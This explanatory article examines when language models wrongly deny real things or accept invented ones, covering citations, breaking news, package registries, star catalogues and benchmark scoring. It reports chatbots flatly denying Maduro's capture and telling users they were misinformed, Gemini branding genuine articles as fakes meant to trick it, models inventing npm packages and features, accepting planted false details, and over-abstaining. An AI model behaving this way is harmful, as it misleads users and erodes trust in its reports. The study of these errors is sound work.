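For most references, a model can deny that the cited work exists once a complete list shows something else in the place the reference names, and searches for the title and authors in several suitable registers find no other version. Until both conditions are met, the model should report only what it has established.

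| What the model has found | What it can say |
|---|---|
| It doesn't recognise the paper and can't search | "I can't tell whether this paper exists. The journal's contents list for volume 14 would show whether it appeared there." |
| One database has no match | "Crossref has no record of it, but Crossref doesn't cover every journal." |
| The issue's contents list does not include it | "That issue has no such article. The paper may have appeared elsewhere." |
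| The issue does not include it, and no register has the title or a similar paper by these authors | "This paper doesn't seem to exist. I checked the journal's contents list, Hale's publications and three indexes." |
| A real paper matches most of the details | "The paper is real, but it came out in 2018 in a different journal." |
| The paper is real but found something else | "The paper exists, but it found no difference in reaction times." |

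For an archive document, a model will rarely get beyond the second row, because there is seldom a complete list of what the folders contain. The best reply then names the archive and the collection to ask about.

A model can reject a few faulty references without searching the registers. Kim and colleagues included some with placeholder author names and some with publication dates in the future.

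## Products and events newer than the model's training

A model's failure to recognise something newer than its training data is no evidence that the thing doesn't exist, as the formula for silence showed. The model therefore has less reason to deny it from memory than in any other case. Chatbots that can search can easily look it up instead, but they don't always do so.

### Four chatbots on the morning of Maduro's capture

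Early on January 3, 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas and flew him out of the country. Shortly before 9 a.m. New York time, Brian Barrett of the technology magazine Wired asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Perplexity advertises "accurate, trusted, and real-time answers". Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the magazine's account at length.

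Hours after the raid that removed Nicolás Maduro from power in Venezuela, ChatGPT said of it, "That didn't happen." It said Maduro was still in power and suggested that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media might explain the confusion. Perplexity replied that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, and that Maduro "remains the Venezuelan president as of late 2025". *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the AI critic Gary Marcus, reports that Claude and Gemini answered correctly. They could have learned of the raid that soon only by searching.

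The words "as of late 2025" show the flaw in Perplexity's reasoning. A record that ends in late 2025 can show that nobody had captured Maduro by then, but not what happened on January 3. The maker's list of lamps, which ended at last month, had the same limit.

Both chatbots rejected the premise of a question, which many models in PhantomBench failed to do, but this time the premise was true. The chatbots also told users who had read accurate news that someone had probably misled them.

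Grok, xAI's chatbot, denied that Mark Carney was prime minister of Canada, although he had held the office since March 2025. The Canadian news site rdnewsnow reports that Grok corrected itself after several prompts from users.

### Why a chatbot that can search may not do so

Wired called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the training data for the version of ChatGPT it used ended in September 2024. The Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers concluded that the chatbot had been inconsistent about when to search, since OpenAI had probably not retrained the model in two days.

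Searching costs money and slows the reply, so chatbots don't do it for every question. An automatic system, often called a router, decides from the wording and context whether to search. Companies don't disclose how their routers work. One likely problem is that a router checks for changes only if it detects signs that something has changed. If it relies on training data in which Maduro is still president, it may treat a question implying that he isn't as a factual mistake rather than a reason to search.

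Perplexity's spokesman gave Wired another explanation, saying the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud." According to CJR, the system devoted less computing power to the question, so the answer may have come from old data.

The Tow Center's comparison doesn't prove that the router was at fault, because there was far more coverage to find by January 5. Marcus, who found the problem gone when he tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett's test, suspected that OpenAI had patched it. A failure to search explains why ChatGPT had no information about the raid, but it doesn't justify the answer "That didn't happen". Even with search off, a rule to neither confirm nor deny such claims would have forbidden that answer.

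Chatbots answer questions about the news much more accurately with search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about stories the BBC had published the same day. With search on, four of the six answered more than 90% correctly. On the questions about American and Canadian news, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51% and 61%. Random guessing among the five options would have given 20%.

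Searching also works less well for some news. Average accuracy was 79% on questions in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. When chatbots answered Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence that an event didn't happen when the event is in an Indian village than when it is in Washington, because the search would miss more of the real events in the village.

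### When a model treats the evidence as fake

In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy described on X how an early-access version of Google's Gemini 3 kept denying that it was 2025. When he gave it articles and images from that year, the model replied that they were fakes and that he was trying to trick it, and it listed "dead giveaways" that AI had generated them. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the search tool off. When he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted the date.

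Karpathy thought he might have been using an earlier version with an outdated system prompt, so Gemini 3 may not usually have behaved this way. But the conversation shows how suspicion can lead a model to reject good evidence.

Suppose a model considers 2024 and 2025 equally likely, and a user responds to its doubts with an article dated 2025. If it is 2025, the chance that the user would produce such an article is 80%. If it is 2024, the user would have to forge one. If the model puts the chance that a user would do so in 2024 at 1%, the article raises the odds that it is 2025 to 80 to 1. If it puts that chance at 40%, the odds rise only to 2 to 1. If it assumes that a user who falsely claims it is 2025 would forge an article as readily as an honest user would find a real one, that chance is also 80%, and the article doesn't change the odds.

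More articles from the same user don't help verify a claim, because the same suspicion applies to all of them. A search result can help because the user doesn't control it.

Some suspicion is reasonable, since testers invent products and forge documents. But training on many such tests could teach a model to treat any surprising claim as another test. Neither Karpathy's conversation nor the Maduro test shows how often this causes false denials. Perplexity's "likely fraud" flag suggests that suspicion can do harm even before a model starts writing, if it leads the system to look less carefully.

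A model should also generally expect users to mention news that isn't in its training data. People use a model only after that data ends, and often for a year or more, so the current date is almost certainly later than anything the data covers. Most users would mention a real event from that period just as they would any other news, even though the model would find it unfamiliar.

People and websites can make the same mistake. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* summarises Wired's article and describes Maduro's capture as "a fabricated scenario" that the magazine used to test chatbots. A model that searches for the capture may also find this page.

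### How often models admit they don't know

Pęzik and colleagues measured how models without search handle questions about events after their training data ends. Their test has 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024. The researchers prompted the models to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. For each model, they found the date after which its answers suddenly got worse and measured how often it declined to answer questions about later events.

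| Model | Later questions it declined (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 12.6 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 32.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.1 |
| Grok 4 | 77.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99 |

Gemma 3 4B answered most of the later questions, and nearly all of those answers were wrong. Its average score was 0.14 out of 2.

The high rates at the bottom of the table partly reflect general caution. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined 28.7% of questions about events before February 2023, well within its training period. The prompt also invited models to decline, which users rarely do. All the questions were about real events, and the test did not count denials separately, so a model could do well on it and still reply "That didn't happen" when a user mentions a real event.

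The test also showed that models can be wrong about their own cutoffs. Grok 4 gave November 2023, a year earlier than the date xAI publishes. GPT-OSS 120B gave September 2021, but its answers, which were never very good, didn't get sharply worse until September 2023. A developer who wants a model to suspend judgement on events after its cutoff therefore needs to give it both the cutoff and today's date.

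### When memory and evidence disagree

An accurate report found by a search helps only if the model accepts it. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested this with true claims about events from 2024 and 2025 that were newer than the models' training data. They took claims that the models had wrongly judged false from memory, gave the models accurate evidence and asked for a new verdict.

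In a separate test, the researchers gave a model false evidence about older claims it had judged correctly. The last column shows how often the model then abandoned its correct verdict, calculated from its accuracy before and after. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Still rejected true news after accurate evidence | Abandoned a correct verdict after false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.7 | 69.3 |
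| Qwen3 32B | 11.5 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.8 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0 | 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.7 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6 | 45.0 |
| Phi-4 | 75.5 | 50.8 |

Llama 3 8B does very well in the first column and worst in the second. On older claims, accurate evidence corrected only 30.8% of its confident mistakes, while false evidence overturned most of its correct verdicts. Its low rate of false denial therefore doesn't show that it could tell good evidence from bad. DeepSeek-V3 was best at resisting false evidence but still rejected more than two fifths of the true news. Phi-4 did badly on both. The larger Llama 3 70B balanced the two better than the 8B version, so newer and larger models may do better than most of the models in the table.

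A weakness of the first column is that every claim about a new event was true, so a model that answered "true" whenever it saw a passage would have made no errors. The models also had to choose between true and false and could not answer "I can't tell".

Several models here rejected accurate reports, whereas most models in FutureBench believed planted ones. The tasks may partly explain the difference. Models in FutureBench had to supply a missing fact and could take one from the passage, while the models here had to judge a claim they had already called false.

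### Real events with false details

Fake material often circulates about real events. On the day American forces captured Maduro, people shared photographs of him under armed guard. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found a watermark from Google's AI tools in some of them. A model that treats the event and the photographs as one claim will either deny a real event or validate a fake picture.

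Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok accepted a false caption placing a video of a Glasgow fire in Tel Aviv, and insisted that a real photograph of the same fire was AI-generated. Models can't reliably recognise even images made by their own company's AI. Gemini called a picture of a protest genuine although Google's Gemini AI had generated it, according to an investigation by the news agency AFP that NDTV reported.

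In August 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) published tests in which it asked several models about fake content and false claims before and after publishing articles correcting them. Models repeated misinformation in both rounds, but some that had been wrong about a fake picture involving the airline Ryanair got it right once the correction was online. Corrections take time to appear, so a search on the first day may find the fake but no correction.

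OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its models through the developer interface, not through ChatGPT. The objection is fair if the results are used to measure ChatGPT, which may have different instructions and search settings.

Suzgun and colleagues tested a subtler kind of false claim by changing one detail of a real news story. One question, about an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, asked for the make-up of the six survivors. The BBC article had described the nine victims, and one of the answer options repeated that description. Models could also answer that there wasn't enough information.

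| Model | Correct on altered questions (%) | Noticed the false detail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 80 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46 | 78 |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 36 |

All four models had answered at least 88% of the ordinary questions correctly. GPT-5 went along with the false detail 64% of the time. Claude's reasoning often mentioned the problem, but Claude still chose a wrong answer. The researchers think models search for material that fits the user's version of events, so a search can make a false detail look better supported. They tested each model on only 100 altered questions, all in English. The questions were written to mislead, so ordinary users' mistakes may cause fewer errors.

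### Invented packages and features

Programmers often build on packages, ready-made code that they install by name from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript. New packages appear every day. *Refusing the Impossible* tested what models do when a package, feature or method doesn't exist. Its 270 faulty requests also included mathematically impossible tasks and misspelled real names. Another 91 requests were similar but could be met.

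In response to the faulty requests, the 17 models wrote code based on something false or nonexistent 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. In most of the other replies, they found a sound way to help, such as correcting a misspelt name.

One request mentioned an npm package called dotenv-vault-lite, which the researchers had made up. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, and 15 other models also failed. MiniMax-M3, the model with the lowest error rate, attributed another invented package to Microsoft, which gave the user one less reason to check it. Models also invented features of real products. When asked about a made-up setting for the Rust compiler, GPT-OSS 120B described the setting as still unstable and supplied a troubleshooting table.

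Models went along with 94% of the requests for invented npm packages but only 14% of those that misspelt a real package's name. A well-formed invented name looks like many real ones, so it is harder to recognise as wrong than a spelling mistake.

Larger models were much better at rejecting impossible tasks, with an error rate of 32% compared with 84% for the smallest models. The gap was smaller for invented packages and features, where the rates were 61% and 88%. This makes sense because a textbook proof that a task is impossible stays true after a model's training ends, but a package missing from the training data may have been released since then.

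In 18% of the errors about invented packages and features, the model wrote ordinary code that used only real tools and attached the invented name to it, for example in a comment. These errors were harder to catch because such code can run. A program that checks every package against the registry would find nothing wrong, and the user would believe that the invented method exists.

Models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that they could have met. This is weak evidence of how often they would wrongly deny that a new package exists, because they did well on these requests and evidently knew most of the tools. A test of such denials would need real packages published after the models' training cutoff.

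A registry gives a model much better grounds for denial than memory does. The public npm registry lists every package users can install from it, so a model that looks up a name today and finds nothing can tell the user that the registry has no such package. The package could still exist in a company's private registry.

### How an invention becomes real

If several models recommend the same invented package, an attacker can register the name and upload harmful code under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting. A programmer who then follows a model's instructions installs the attacker's code. Checking only that the name is in the registry doesn't prevent this, because the package now exists.

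A name can also belong to something else by chance. MiniMax-M2.7 recommended a Python package called pywfm for reading oscilloscope files. The existing package with that name dates from 2015 and does statistical modelling unrelated to oscilloscopes.

A package can exist without being the one the model described. If a model recommends a package from memory and the registry shows that it was first released after the model's training data ends, the model can't have learned about that package in training.

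A model's invention can also come true harmlessly. In 2025, Adrian Holovaty, a founder of the sheet-music website Soundslice, said ChatGPT had been telling people that the site could import guitar music written as plain text. It couldn't, but so many users tried that the company built the feature. ChatGPT's original claim was a false validation, although it later became true. The invented disease bixonimania could not become real this way, because writing about a disease does not cause it.

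### A new model and an invented one

Suppose users ask Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data end in June 2026, whether GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Vesper can make pictures. Sol is a real OpenAI model from late 2026, while Vesper is a name made up for this example.

Fable 5.1 can't tell the two apart from memory, because it has no record of either and both names begin with the familiar "GPT". It can infer from OpenAI's frequent releases that there is probably a new GPT model by now, but this supports Vesper as much as Sol. Under the scoring used for the lamps, it should suspend judgement on both, even if it gives each a 90% chance of being real.

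A search can help distinguish a real new product from an invented one. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a page on the website of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), links to a November 2026 story whose illustration it credits to "GPT 6.2 Sol". Though it is a picture credit, this is good evidence that the model exists. The institute had apparently used the model, so it is a source independent of OpenAI's own announcement.

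Suppose a search for Vesper finds only a page that speculates about its release date without giving a source. People sometimes write such pages to attract visitors, so Fable 5.1 should look for a list of OpenAI's models. If OpenAI publishes a complete and current list that doesn't include Vesper, the company doesn't offer a model under that name, though it might use the name internally.

| Step | GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6.2 Vesper |
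|---|---|---|
| Memory | No record | No record |
| Answer without search | "I can't tell whether this model exists. I wouldn't expect to know about one released after June 2026. OpenAI's website should list it." | The same |
| Search | A picture credit from an organisation that used it | One page of speculation, and no entry in OpenAI's list |
| Answer after search | "Yes. Stanford's AI institute credited it with an illustration in November 2026." | "OpenAI doesn't list a model called GPT-6.2 Vesper as of today. Where did you see the name?" |

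If the search tool fails, Fable 5.1 should give both users the answer in the second row. The answer in the last row needs the words "as of today" because OpenAI could release a model called Vesper next month, and the user may read the answer after that.

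## Astronomical objects

How much a model can infer from not recognising an astronomical object depends largely on how bright the object is supposed to be. If a user mentions a star that has supposedly outshone Sirius for years, and the model doesn't recognise it, the model can safely deny that the star exists, because anyone who looked up could have seen it. But failing to recognise the catalogue number of a faint star is no evidence that the star doesn't exist.

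The largest catalogue of faint stars comes from the European Space Agency's (ESA) Gaia telescope. ESA released the fourth version, DR4, on December 2, 2026 (Observatoire de Paris, *Gaia DR4*, 2026). It has about 2 billion objects in its main table and 2.8 billion in all (ESA, *Gaia DR4 content*). A billion stars is only about 1% of the Galaxy's total (telescoper, *Gaia DR4 Day!*, 2026), so most stars have no entry in any catalogue.

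A model may not know about a star that became bright only recently. In a nova, a faint star flares up, sometimes within hours, until people can see it without a telescope. If a user says that a bright new star appeared last week, a model without search should suspend judgement.

### How catalogue names work

Few stars have proper names. The International Astronomical Union (IAU) adopts these names and lists them in its Catalog of Star Names (IAU, *Guidelines for Star Names*, 2025). Most other objects have only designations. Under IAU rules, a designation consists of an acronym for the catalogue and a sequence that identifies the object within it (IAU, 2018).

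The sequence may be a running number or a position. In NGC 205, it is a running number from the New General Catalogue (NGC), a list of 7,840 nebulae and star clusters that the astronomer John Dreyer published in 1888. In RX J1426.8+6950, it is a position at right ascension 14 hours 26.8 minutes and declination +69 degrees 50 minutes. Right ascension and declination are the sky's equivalents of longitude and latitude.

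One object can have several designations. QSO B004848–4242.8 and QSO J005109–4226.5 are the same quasar, named from its coordinates for 1950 and for 2000. The two sets differ because the slow wobble of the Earth's axis shifts the coordinates of everything in the sky. An unfamiliar designation may therefore belong to a familiar object. A name can also stay the same after the coordinates shift. The star BD +25 9 is now at a declination of 26 degrees, so a model would be wrong to reject the name because it doesn't match the star's position.

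A model can tell that some designations are faulty without a search, but a faulty designation may still come from a real object.

| Designation | What a check shows | Is there a real object? |
|---|---|---|
| NGC 9000 | The catalogue ends at 7840 | Perhaps, if the user mistyped a digit |
| RX J1475.8+6950 | An hour has no 75th minute | Perhaps, for the same reason |
| GRO J317-85 | A zero is missing before the 3 | Yes, the name is only badly written |
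| NGC 6166A | Dreyer's catalogue has no letters | Yes, and more than one galaxy has had this name |
| NGC 2529 | The form is correct and the number is in range | No, there is nothing at the recorded position |

The letter in NGC 6166A follows a naming practice that began after the original catalogue. Erdmann explains in *Acknowledgements & Introduction to The Historically Corrected New General Catalogue* that early twentieth-century astronomers often named an uncatalogued galaxy after the nearest NGC object and added a letter. One of them, Philip Keenan, called his names temporary in 1936, but many such names survived. A model that checks only the original catalogue would wrongly reject them.

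The French observer Guillaume Bigourdan recorded NGC 2529 and NGC 2531 on one night out of four. Corwin (1999), in *An Historical Perspective*, concludes that neither exists and that Bigourdan probably saw a faint illusion of the kind tired observers see at the limit of their telescopes. A catalogue entry shows that somebody reported an object, which is weaker evidence that the object exists than a photograph of it.

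Catalogues also differ in how many of their possible numbers they use. The NGC uses every number from 1 to 7840, so a mistyped digit usually gives a different real entry. Gaia's third release, DR3, has about 1.8 billion objects, but its numbers encode positions in the sky and can be as high as 6.9 billion billion. Only about one possible number in four billion belongs to an object. A mistyped Gaia number therefore almost always matches no object, although the star the user meant is real.

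### Which registers can settle a question

A model with search can start by looking up the acronym in the object's name. The CDS, a data centre in Strasbourg, runs a dictionary of about 22,360 such acronyms. According to the IAU's *Commission B2 WG Designations & Nomenclature*, this dictionary underlies two large databases, SIMBAD and NED, and Sesame, a service that finds objects by name. SIMBAD covers objects outside the Solar System, and NED covers those outside our Galaxy. The Minor Planet Center lists asteroids, comets and interstellar visitors, and NASA's Exoplanet Archive lists planets of other stars.

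Under the rule about complete sources, each catalogue can refute only claims about what it covers. For example, companies sell certificates that name a star after a customer. The IAU's catalogue can show that "Martha's Light" is not an official star name, but the star on Martha's certificate may well exist. Gaia's main table leaves out asteroids and other Solar System objects, which have a separate table. DR4 also has a separate table for very bright stars, which covers 49 of the 51 brightest. A famous star may therefore be missing from the main table because it is too bright.

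Databases also contain mistakes. Harold Corwin, an astronomer who worked on NED, writes in NED's *Accurate Positions for the NGC and IC objects* that many of the database's NGC identifications used to be wrong. He had corrected almost all of them by 2006, but still told readers to trust his own files where they differed from NED.

### Neptune and Vulcan

In the 1840s, Uranus was drifting away from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to pull it off course, and wrote to the Berlin Observatory. On September 23, 1846, Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest compared that part of the sky with a new star chart and found Neptune, a point of light that was not on the chart, within one degree of the predicted place. Its absence from the chart was evidence for a new object, because the chart was good enough that it should have shown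 a star of that brightness.

Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. In 1859, Le Verrier proposed that one or more unseen bodies between Mercury and the Sun were responsible. A country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, then told him he had seen a dark spot cross the Sun that March. Le Verrier questioned him, believed him and worked out an orbit for the supposed planet, which became known as Vulcan. During an eclipse in 1878, two American astronomers, James Watson and Lewis Swift, reported seeing unknown objects near the Sun.

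Vulcan does not exist. In 1915, Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for Mercury's motion without another planet. Early failures to find Vulcan were weak evidence against it, because the Sun's glare could have hidden a small planet. Eclipse photographs from the early 1900s were much stronger evidence, because they would have shown objects far fainter than those Watson and Swift reported.

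Le Verrier had good reasons to predict both Neptune and Vulcan, and his success with Neptune made Vulcan more believable. But other astronomers could find Neptune again on the following nights, while nobody could reliably find Vulcan.

### Galaxies marked "nonexistent"

In 1973, Jack Sulentic and William Tifft published the Revised New General Catalogue (RNGC), for which they checked Dreyer's list against photographs of the sky. They marked 793 entries as nonexistent. Erdmann reports that the NGC/IC Project, a group of professional and amateur astronomers, later reduced the number of objects it could not find to 82.

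Many of Dreyer's entries were duplicates or stars that an observer had mistaken for nebulae, so the figure of 711 is not a count of lost nebulae that were found. Corwin objects to calling such a star nonexistent, because the observer saw a real object and only misidentified it.

In *The "Non-Existent" Star Clusters of the RNGC*, Archinal examined 229 objects, mostly star clusters that the RNGC had marked as nonexistent or misidentified. He confirmed that 99 existed in some form, found that five were duplicates, and judged that one probably did not exist. He had too little evidence to decide on the other 124 and asked readers to observe them. Treating those 124 as nonexistent because nobody had confirmed them would have repeated the RNGC's mistake.

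The RNGC missed real objects mainly because it relied on inaccurate positions. According to Gottlieb, an amateur astronomer who has observed most of the NGC, it marked an entry as nonexistent if nothing suitable lay within 5 arcminutes of the published position, about a sixth of the full Moon's width. Many nineteenth-century positions were off by more than that. For example, the NGC gave the wrong coordinates for Copeland's septet, a group of seven galaxies. Dreyer published the right ones in 1895, but the RNGC still listed all seven galaxies as nonexistent.

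Corwin blames time pressure, since Sulentic and Tifft had only three summers to finish. They relied almost entirely on the NGC's positions and ignored the discoverers' own notes, which often described nearby stars in enough detail to identify the object. They also made the opposite error, giving catalogue numbers to several flaws in the photographs.

Someone who looked up the RNGC might not suspect any of this, because KPNO's *Available Catalogs* describes it as incorporating the many corrections found over the years, with every object checked on photographs except about 90 in the southern sky. A model that found this description could reasonably take "nonexistent" as the result of a thorough search. Few professionals were likely to correct the RNGC because, as Corwin writes on his NED page, most of the faint objects no longer interested them.

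### A planet that was probably dust

In 2008, astronomers announced that the Hubble Space Telescope had photographed a planet near the star Fomalhaut. They called it Fomalhaut b, and in 2015 the IAU named it Dagon. In 2020, András Gáspár and George Rieke reported that the object had faded and spread out, as a cloud of dust from a collision would, and argued that there had never been a planet.

If a user asks how heavy Dagon is, the model should answer that astronomers once took it for a planet but now think it was a dust cloud. Giving a planet's mass would wrongly imply that Dagon is a planet. Saying that Dagon doesn't exist would also mislead the user, because the name is official and Hubble did photograph something. A model that easily recognises the name may still get this wrong, because twelve years of articles described Dagon as a planet.

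### Tests of language models

There seems to be no published test of language models built around invented stars, planets or galaxies, but two other tests come close.

In one question, Ravichander and colleagues asked Llama 3 70B for three planets in the Solar System whose names end in "a", and allowed it to reply "no response" if it could not answer. There are no such planets, but the model answered "Alba; Neptuna; Pluta". A model of that size can certainly list the eight planets, so it had the evidence to reject the question but didn't use it. This single reply doesn't show how often models make such mistakes.

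*AstroAlertBench* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell real objects from false alarms in telescope images. It used 1,500 alerts from a survey of the northern sky, with 300 each of supernovae, asteroids, variable stars, active galaxies and "bogus" alerts caused by faults in the images. For each alert, the model received a new picture, an older picture of the same place, the difference between them and some measurements.

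Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning correctly judged whether the object was real 86.6% of the time, and GPT-5.4 without it did so 77.5% of the time. For comparison, a program that always answered "real" would score 80%. Most of the smaller Qwen models almost always answered "real", identifying fewer than 4% of the bogus alerts. The researchers also asked some models to re-examine 35 alerts they had been unsure about. Opus 4.7 corrected some of its mistakes without changing any right answers to wrong ones, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed none of its answers but rated its reasoning more highly.

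These models judged pictures, so the results are only weak evidence of how they would treat an invented name. But the results do show that a model can have a strong bias towards "real" that is not apparent from its overall accuracy.

### Three questions

**An invented bright planet.** A user asks which evening is best for seeing Orvane, supposedly a planet as bright as Jupiter. The model should first consider whether Orvane could be another language's name for a known planet, as Shukra is Hindi for Venus. If it isn't, the model can deny that the planet exists. Suppose the model would recognise 99.99% of real planets this bright. Then even if nine in ten unfamiliar planet names from users were real, the formula for silence would give about a 0.1% chance that Orvane exists. Orvane couldn't be a recent discovery either, because planets don't flare up as novas do, and people would have been watching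 one this bright for thousands of years.

> There is no planet called Orvane that is as bright as Jupiter. People would have known about it since ancient times. If you've seen a bright, steady light in the evening, it may have been Venus or Jupiter.

Another user asks for the distance to a faint star, Gaia DR3 2061584303059753088. The number is made up for this example, but it has the right length and is below the catalogue's upper limit. The model's failure to recognise it is no evidence either way. As with a citation, how likely the number is to be real depends mostly on where the user got it.

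> I can't tell whether that number belongs to a star. It has the right form for a Gaia number, but I wouldn't expect to recognise an individual one. The Gaia archive would show whether it is in DR3, and would usually give a parallax, from which you can estimate the distance.

A model with search should look up the number in DR3 itself. ESA warns users not to look for a DR3 star in DR4 by its old number, because an object in one release may have no counterpart in the other, or several counterparts. If the number is not in DR3, the model can say so, but it cannot deny that the user's star exists. It should ask the user to check the digits.

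**An interstellar object found after the cutoff.** A third user asks a model whose training data end in May 2025 how fast 3I/ATLAS is moving. The training data describe two objects that came from outside the Solar System, 1I/ʻOumuamua and 2I/Borisov. That list is complete only up to May 2025, so the absence of 3I/ATLAS doesn't show that it is invented. Astronomers would give the next such object this name if the ATLAS survey found it, but someone making up an object could work out the same name, so the name doesn't settle whether the object exists.

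> I can't tell whether 3I/ATLAS exists. I know of two interstellar objects, and the third would have a name starting with 3I, so it could be newer than my training data. The Minor Planet Center would list it. If it is real, it is moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it.

A search would show that the ATLAS survey found the object on July 1, 2025, travelling at about 60 kilometres a second. If the user had asked about "40I/ATLAS" instead, that object could exist only if astronomers had found 38 more interstellar objects since the model's cutoff. The model should then put the chance that it exists much lower, unless many years might have passed.

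## Testing and training a model for both errors

A model that denied or refused everything would get full marks on a test of only invented things. A useful test must also include real things, and it must distinguish a model that is good at telling the two apart from one that says "no" a lot.

### Separating discrimination from bias

Testers can use signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, to measure both errors. Suppose they ask two models whether each of 200 things exists, and half of the things are real.

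| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real things it calls real | 80% | 50% |
| Invented things it calls real | 20% | 5% |
| Correct on the invented things | 80% | 95% |
| Correct on all the things | 80% | 72.5% |
| Discrimination | 1.68 | 1.64 |
| Bias towards "not real" | 0 | 0.82 |

The theory assumes that each thing seems more or less familiar to the model, and that the model says "real" when the familiarity is above some threshold. The familiarity of invented things follows a bell curve, and that of real things follows another bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. Discrimination, usually written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations:

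*d′* = *z*(share of real things called real) − *z*(share of invented things called real)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(80%) = 0.84 and *z*(5%) = −1.64. *d′* is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 for model A and 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 for model B. The bias is the average of the two *z* values with its sign reversed.

Model B accepts a quarter as many invented things as model A. This difference comes from B's bias, since A could match B's rate by raising its own threshold. At a threshold that let through 5% of the invented things, A would still accept about 52% of the real ones, slightly more than B does.

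If a model gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, testers can use the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't assume bell curves. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real thing gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect discrimination gives 100%.

Psychologists have long tested people in a similar way. In 2003, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published an over-claiming questionnaire that asks people how familiar they are with 150 names and terms, a fifth of which are invented. Someone who claims to know everything rates both real and invented items as familiar, while a knowledgeable and honest person gives high ratings only to real ones. The psychologists used the same ratings to calculate one score for accuracy and another for the tendency to over-claim. Accuracy was related to intelligence, and over-claiming to narcissism.

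The questionnaire asks about familiarity, though, and "I've never heard of it" is an honest answer about an obscure real thing. It doesn't measure how often people then conclude that the thing doesn't exist. A test for language models needs to measure that too.

### Equal knowledge, unequal guessing

In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 25 models about randomly chosen people and things from the database Wikidata. One question asked for an overview of the actor Robin Williams, including his occupation, place of birth and children. A program sorted the replies into those that fitted the subject, those that did not (hallucinations) and abstentions.

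| Model | Fitted the subject | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8 | 30.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8 | 58.7 | 2.5 |

By this measure, the two models recognised the same number of subjects. Llama hallucinated about half as often as Gemma because it declined about half of the questions on subjects it did not recognise, while Gemma tried to answer nearly all of them.

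Models can also abstain too often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.4% of the questions and GPT-OSS 20B declined 55.9%. Such models benefit from the scoring, which gives one point for an abstention and up to three for correct facts in a reply. A model that declined every question would get a third of the available points before an adjustment for difficulty, and six of the 25 models scored less than that.

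Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a larger test of the same kind, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). An AI agent wrote its 6,000 hard questions from authoritative sources on subjects such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory and are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully correct, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know.

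These rates differ widely between models. In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In November, the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Claude Fable 5.1 had a high rate but gave the most correct answers, 68%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 46, so it was wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly two thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. Carbon knew less than Fable 5.1 but was better at recognising what it didn't know.

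None of these rates measures false denial. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. If a model replied that there was no such case, that would be a false denial. But the grading model can only mark replies as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. It would mark the denial either as incorrect, like a wrong case name, or as not attempted, like "I don't know".

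The questions also give models few chances to make this error with new things, since fewer than 2% of the original set concerned facts that first became available in 2025. All the questions are based on real sources, so the test does equally little to show whether a model would accept an invented court case.

### Two flaws in common tests

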